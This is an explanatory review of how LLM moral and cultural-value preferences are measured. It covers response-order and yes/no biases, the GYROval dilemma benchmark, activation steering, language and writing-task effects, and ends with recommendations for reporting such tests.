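As in questionnaires, reversing a yes-or-no question can reveal a response bias, but not its cause. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether it approves of Lena taking the job and when asked whether it opposes her taking it. The cause could be a bias toward the word "no", toward the option printed last, or toward rejecting whatever the question proposes.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these explanations by testing ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 dilemmas about harming someone or breaking a moral rule for the greater good. Huang varied the verb (approve or oppose) and the order of "yes" and "no", then repeated the test with neutral labels such as A and B. The scale runs from −1, for a model that always answers "no" to both the approve and oppose questions, to +1, for one that always answers "yes"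 to both.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from its position. With neutral labels, it had no clear tendency to reject proposals. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning scored −0.08, so an ordinary check would not have flagged it. But with neutral labels, it had a bias of +0.42 toward affirming whatever the question proposed. A bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled this out in the yes-or-no version.

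A dilemma with two named actions avoids this problem. Huang also got good results by letting models state their decision in free text and having another model record which action they chose. Judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the decisions that both scored. Recording the chosen action is much easier than identifying the values in a text, which caused a lot of trouble in the STONIC study.

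Survey-style tests are sensitive to format too. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 opinion questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2411. They varied the format by reversing the answer scale or asking for the answer in words instead of a number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the typical difference between countries.

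Their implicit measure was a hiring task in which models said which version of a cover letter they preferred, after GPT-4o had rewritten it in opposing cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Changing the model's role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach significantly changed its preferences on three of Hofstede's six dimensions: individualism, long-term orientation and uncertainty avoidance. Asking for reasons also changed preferences on three dimensions. The researchers consider the change of role trivial, but it may not be, because an applicant might reasonably admire a letter that a manager would not.

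The effect sizes reported for the hiring task may be misleading because the formula multiplies each condition's average by its share of the data before subtracting. Two conditions of different sizes can therefore seem to differ even if their averages are equal. This may be why an effect of 0.298 was not significant while one of 0.283 was. The significance tests are more reliable because they kept the group sizes fixed.

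Khan and colleagues also revisited a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o favored some of the 11 countries over others on a four-point scale without a middle option, but chose "no preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale. Mahajan and colleagues found something similar when they let models decline to choose between values.

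The researchers also grouped countries, or models imitating countries, by only one or two Hofstede dimensions. These groups matched those based on all six dimensions hardly better than chance, so a model that resembles Sweden on individualism may resemble it on little else.

### GYROval: 224 dilemmas in four roles

Didenko and colleagues designed GYROval to measure how much role, subject, language and temperature matter. Its 224 distinct dilemmas cover every combination of:

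- **Seven themes:** arts, education, family, lifestyle, science, wellness and work.
- **Four roles:** advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing on a person's behalf, and judging someone else's behavior.
- **Eight value facets:** agnosticism, relativism, scepticism and defiance for the sacred–secular axis, and autonomy, choice, equality and voice for the obedient–emancipative axis.

The two axes are versions of the Inglehart–Welzel axes. In Lena's case, a model might advise her, answer the firm's email as her assistant, make the decision for her, or say whether she was right to leave.

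Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the dilemmas. Three experts approved 91 of the first batch, and those 91 served as examples for the rest. The researchers gave the test to 20 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and several Russian models. Two of the Russian models, YandexGPT and Alice AI LLM, gave identical answers throughout, so the test effectively covered 19 models. Eleven models also took the test in Russian and at a higher temperature.

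Each model answered every dilemma at least 30 times at temperature 0. Most models gave almost the same answers every time, so a model's 6,750 or more answers typically carried about as much information as 227 independent ones.

### Measuring whether rankings agree

The researchers ranked the models by pole share within each role and compared the four rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical. Without ties, the formula is:

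W = 12S / (m² × (n³ − n))

Here m is the number of rankings, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank total and the average total. If three models rank 1, 2, 3 as advisers and 1, 3, 2 as judges, their totals are 2, 5 and 5, the average is 4, and S is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. W is then (12 × 6) / (4 × 24) = 0.75.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because random rankings give an average W of 1/m, where m is the number of rankings. That average is 0.5 for two rankings, 0.25 for four and 0.14 for seven, so a W of 0.75 is much stronger evidence of agreement with seven rankings than with two.

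Even if the models were perfectly stable, the correlation between their rankings would not always reach 1, because each role and theme has its own dilemmas. The researchers estimated the highest correlation they could expect by shuffling dilemmas between roles or themes, then compared the actual average correlation with that estimate.

| What changed | Chance level of W | W, obedient–emancipative | W, sacred–secular | Share of the highest expected correlation (same order) |
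|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role (4) | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 82%, 62% |
| Theme (7) | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 86%, 95% |
| Language (2) | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 90%, 79% |
| Temperature (2) | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 97%, 99% |

In every case, the rankings agreed more than chance would explain. Changing the role shifted them most, and changing the temperature shifted them least. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, but models in the middle moved a lot, so small differences in rank mean little. On the obedient–emancipative axis, for example, T-Lite was 19th in one role and fourth in another.

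The scores themselves were much less stable. Averaged over all the models, the share of answers on the counted pole (the emancipative or secular side) was:

| Role | Pole share |
|---|---|
| Judging someone else's behavior | 0.797 |
| Advising | 0.669 |
| Choosing on a person's behalf | 0.619 |
| Acting as an agent | 0.573 |

Scores were 0.224 higher for judging other people than for acting, a gap of more than a fifth of the scale. The theme made almost as much difference, with scores ranging from 0.549 for science to 0.756 for family. A developer could therefore make a model look more emancipative just by testing it on more family dilemmas and judgments of other people.

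Models might be more willing to accept Lena's independence after she has left than to help her leave. But the dilemmas also differ between roles, so some of the gap may come from the stories. To isolate the effect of role, researchers would have to rewrite the same story for all four roles.

The same limitation affects the scores for individual models. On the obedient–emancipative axis, the difference between a model's highest and lowest role scores ranged from 0.071 for DeepSeek v3.2 to 0.461 for GigaChat 2 Max. Each role score is based on only 28 dilemmas. If a model's true pole share were 0.7 in every role, chance variation in which dilemmas each role got would still produce a difference of about 0.18 on average. GigaChat's difference is too large to be explained by this variation, but GPT-5's 0.311 is less clear, and the smallest differences are no evidence of a role effect.

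### A possible preference for the second option

GYROval's main weakness is its fixed option order. In 129 (91.5%) of the 141 items that the researchers could classify by the wording of their options, the answer counted toward the score came second. A model's score is therefore almost the same as how often it picked the second option. For each role, the average score and the average rate of picking the second option differ by no more than 0.006.

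Suppose two models have identical values and would both choose the counted pole 60% of the time. One falls back on the second option in a fifth of the dilemmas, and the other falls back on the first. If 91.5% held for all the items, their scores would be:

0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.915 = 0.66

0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.085 = 0.50

Position alone accounts for the difference of about 0.17, which is more than half the gap between the lowest- and highest-scoring models in the study (0.551 and 0.839).

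A habit like this could also explain part of GYROval's most encouraging result, the stability of its rankings. A model that favors the second option whatever the role, theme or language will rank higher in all of them. Didenko and colleagues report that a pilot found no substantial order effect, but they no longer have its sample size or results. They plan to retest some of the models with the options in both orders.

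No people have answered the dilemmas, so a score of 0.7 can't show whether a model is more secular than people in Russia or the United States. The researchers also used only one prompt template, so the stable rankings don't show whether rewording the prompt would change the results.

### Looking inside five open models

Didenko and colleagues also examined activations in Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3-8B, A-vibe and T-Lite, with Qwen2.5-7B as a control. They selected 120 dilemmas on which the models tended to disagree, although 25 of them produced no disagreement. Simple classifiers predicted the four main models' choices from their activations with 68% to 97% accuracy. The 97% was for Gemma, where always guessing its most common kind of answer would already have been right 90% of the time.

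The researchers then steered the models with the average difference in activations between the two kinds of choice. At the most effective layer, this reversed between 50% and 100% of the choices. Steering with a difference taken from another model sometimes worked too. On the sacred–secular axis, the difference from T-Lite reversed all nine choices tested in Qwen3, but the difference from Qwen3 reversed only one of nine in T-Lite. These rates are very imprecise because there were so few dilemmas.

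As with other steering vectors, successfully steering the model doesn't show what the direction represents. The option counted as secular was usually listed second, so the direction might represent "choose the second option" instead of "favor secular values". The study had 40 control dilemmas on which the models agreed, but it did not use them in the activation analysis. Reversing the option order would be an even better check, because a direction that represents a value should push the model toward the same action in both orders.

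### Language

Translating GYROval into Russian changed the scores only slightly. Ten of the eleven models moved toward the emancipative pole, and the average change was 0.029 on that axis and 0.036 on the other. The models that changed most came from both Russian and Chinese developers, while the two Yandex models hardly changed. No single dilemma showed a significant difference between the two languages after correction for multiple tests. A few translations were much shorter or longer than the originals, so the wording may not have matched.

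Won and colleagues found a larger effect when they translated their dilemmas from Korean to English. For the eight models they compared, the probability of choosing a given option changed by about 0.20 per dilemma, and each model changed its preferred option on two to six of the 18 dilemmas.

These results may not conflict, because the two studies measured different things. If English makes a model choose self-direction more often in one dilemma and less often in another, the changes cancel out in a GYROval score, but the Korean study counts both. Many answers can therefore change while the average stays almost the same. A user like Lena would notice a changed answer, because she asks about one dilemma, whereas the score averages 112.

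Language mattered more in an earlier study by Didenko and colleagues than in GYROval. The earlier study used short attitude questions based on Hofstede's dimensions, and changing the language often affected a model's answers more than switching models did. The researchers attribute the difference to GYROval's more detailed scenarios, but the two studies also used different models and value frameworks. Farid and colleagues found that language affects models' moral judgments too, but doesn't reliably move them toward the views of that language's speakers.

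### News articles, school essays and vlogs

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's preferences depend on what it is writing, since people often ask models to write something rather than to state a view. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose between pairs of options, shown in both orders, while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task.

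In one experiment, five models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has the more interesting culture. Changing the task produced a significant difference in 37% of the comparisons between tasks, both overall and for Llama 3.3 70B alone. For Llama, rewording the prompt produced one in 10% of comparisons, and changing the temperature did so in 5%, the rate expected by chance. All five models ranked poorer countries relatively higher when writing a video script and richer countries relatively higher when they had no task. Researchers therefore shouldn't treat a prompt without a task as neutral.

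The second experiment covered 50 outcomes, including lives saved, money gained and an AI system avoiding shutdown. The overall rankings were very similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks.

The researchers also calculated how much of one outcome a model would trade for another. For a typical pair, the highest of the five exchange rates was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of this gap must be noise, since the highest of five estimates will always exceed the lowest, and a ratio can change sharply when one outcome is valued near zero. Still, anyone who claims that a model values one life at a fixed multiple of another needs to specify the task.

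In a smaller study, Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write texts in the five contexts and scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. The average W was 0.66, and they concluded that the ranking of models depends on context. Didenko and colleagues got similar figures for roles, 0.74 and 0.51, but concluded that rankings are stable. Trhlik's team compared its figure with perfect agreement, while Didenko's team compared its figures with chance. The models in the smaller study also differed by only about 0.3 percentage points, so tiny changes could reorder them, while GYROval's models were up to 29 points apart.

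### What a report should state

Averaging over more dilemmas, wordings and runs reduces random error. It doesn't remove the effect of a choice that stays the same throughout, such as the model, temperature or scoring method. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends reporting how much the result changes when researchers vary those choices. Khan and colleagues also recommend registering the method in advance, which makes it harder to select a convenient result. A report on a forced-choice test of cultural values should state:

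- the exact model version, test date, temperature, reasoning setting and any background instructions, and whether the researchers used an app or a direct interface;
- the full prompt in every wording and language;
- the score for each option order, and how often the model kept the same letter after the options swapped places;
- the number of refusals and neutral answers, and how the researchers scored them;
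- separate scores for each role, theme and writing task, with the number of dilemmas behind each;
- a margin of error based on the number of dilemmas, not the number of runs;
- who wrote and checked the dilemmas, and whether people from the cultures in question have answered them;
- which scoring rules and comparisons the researchers chose before they saw the results.
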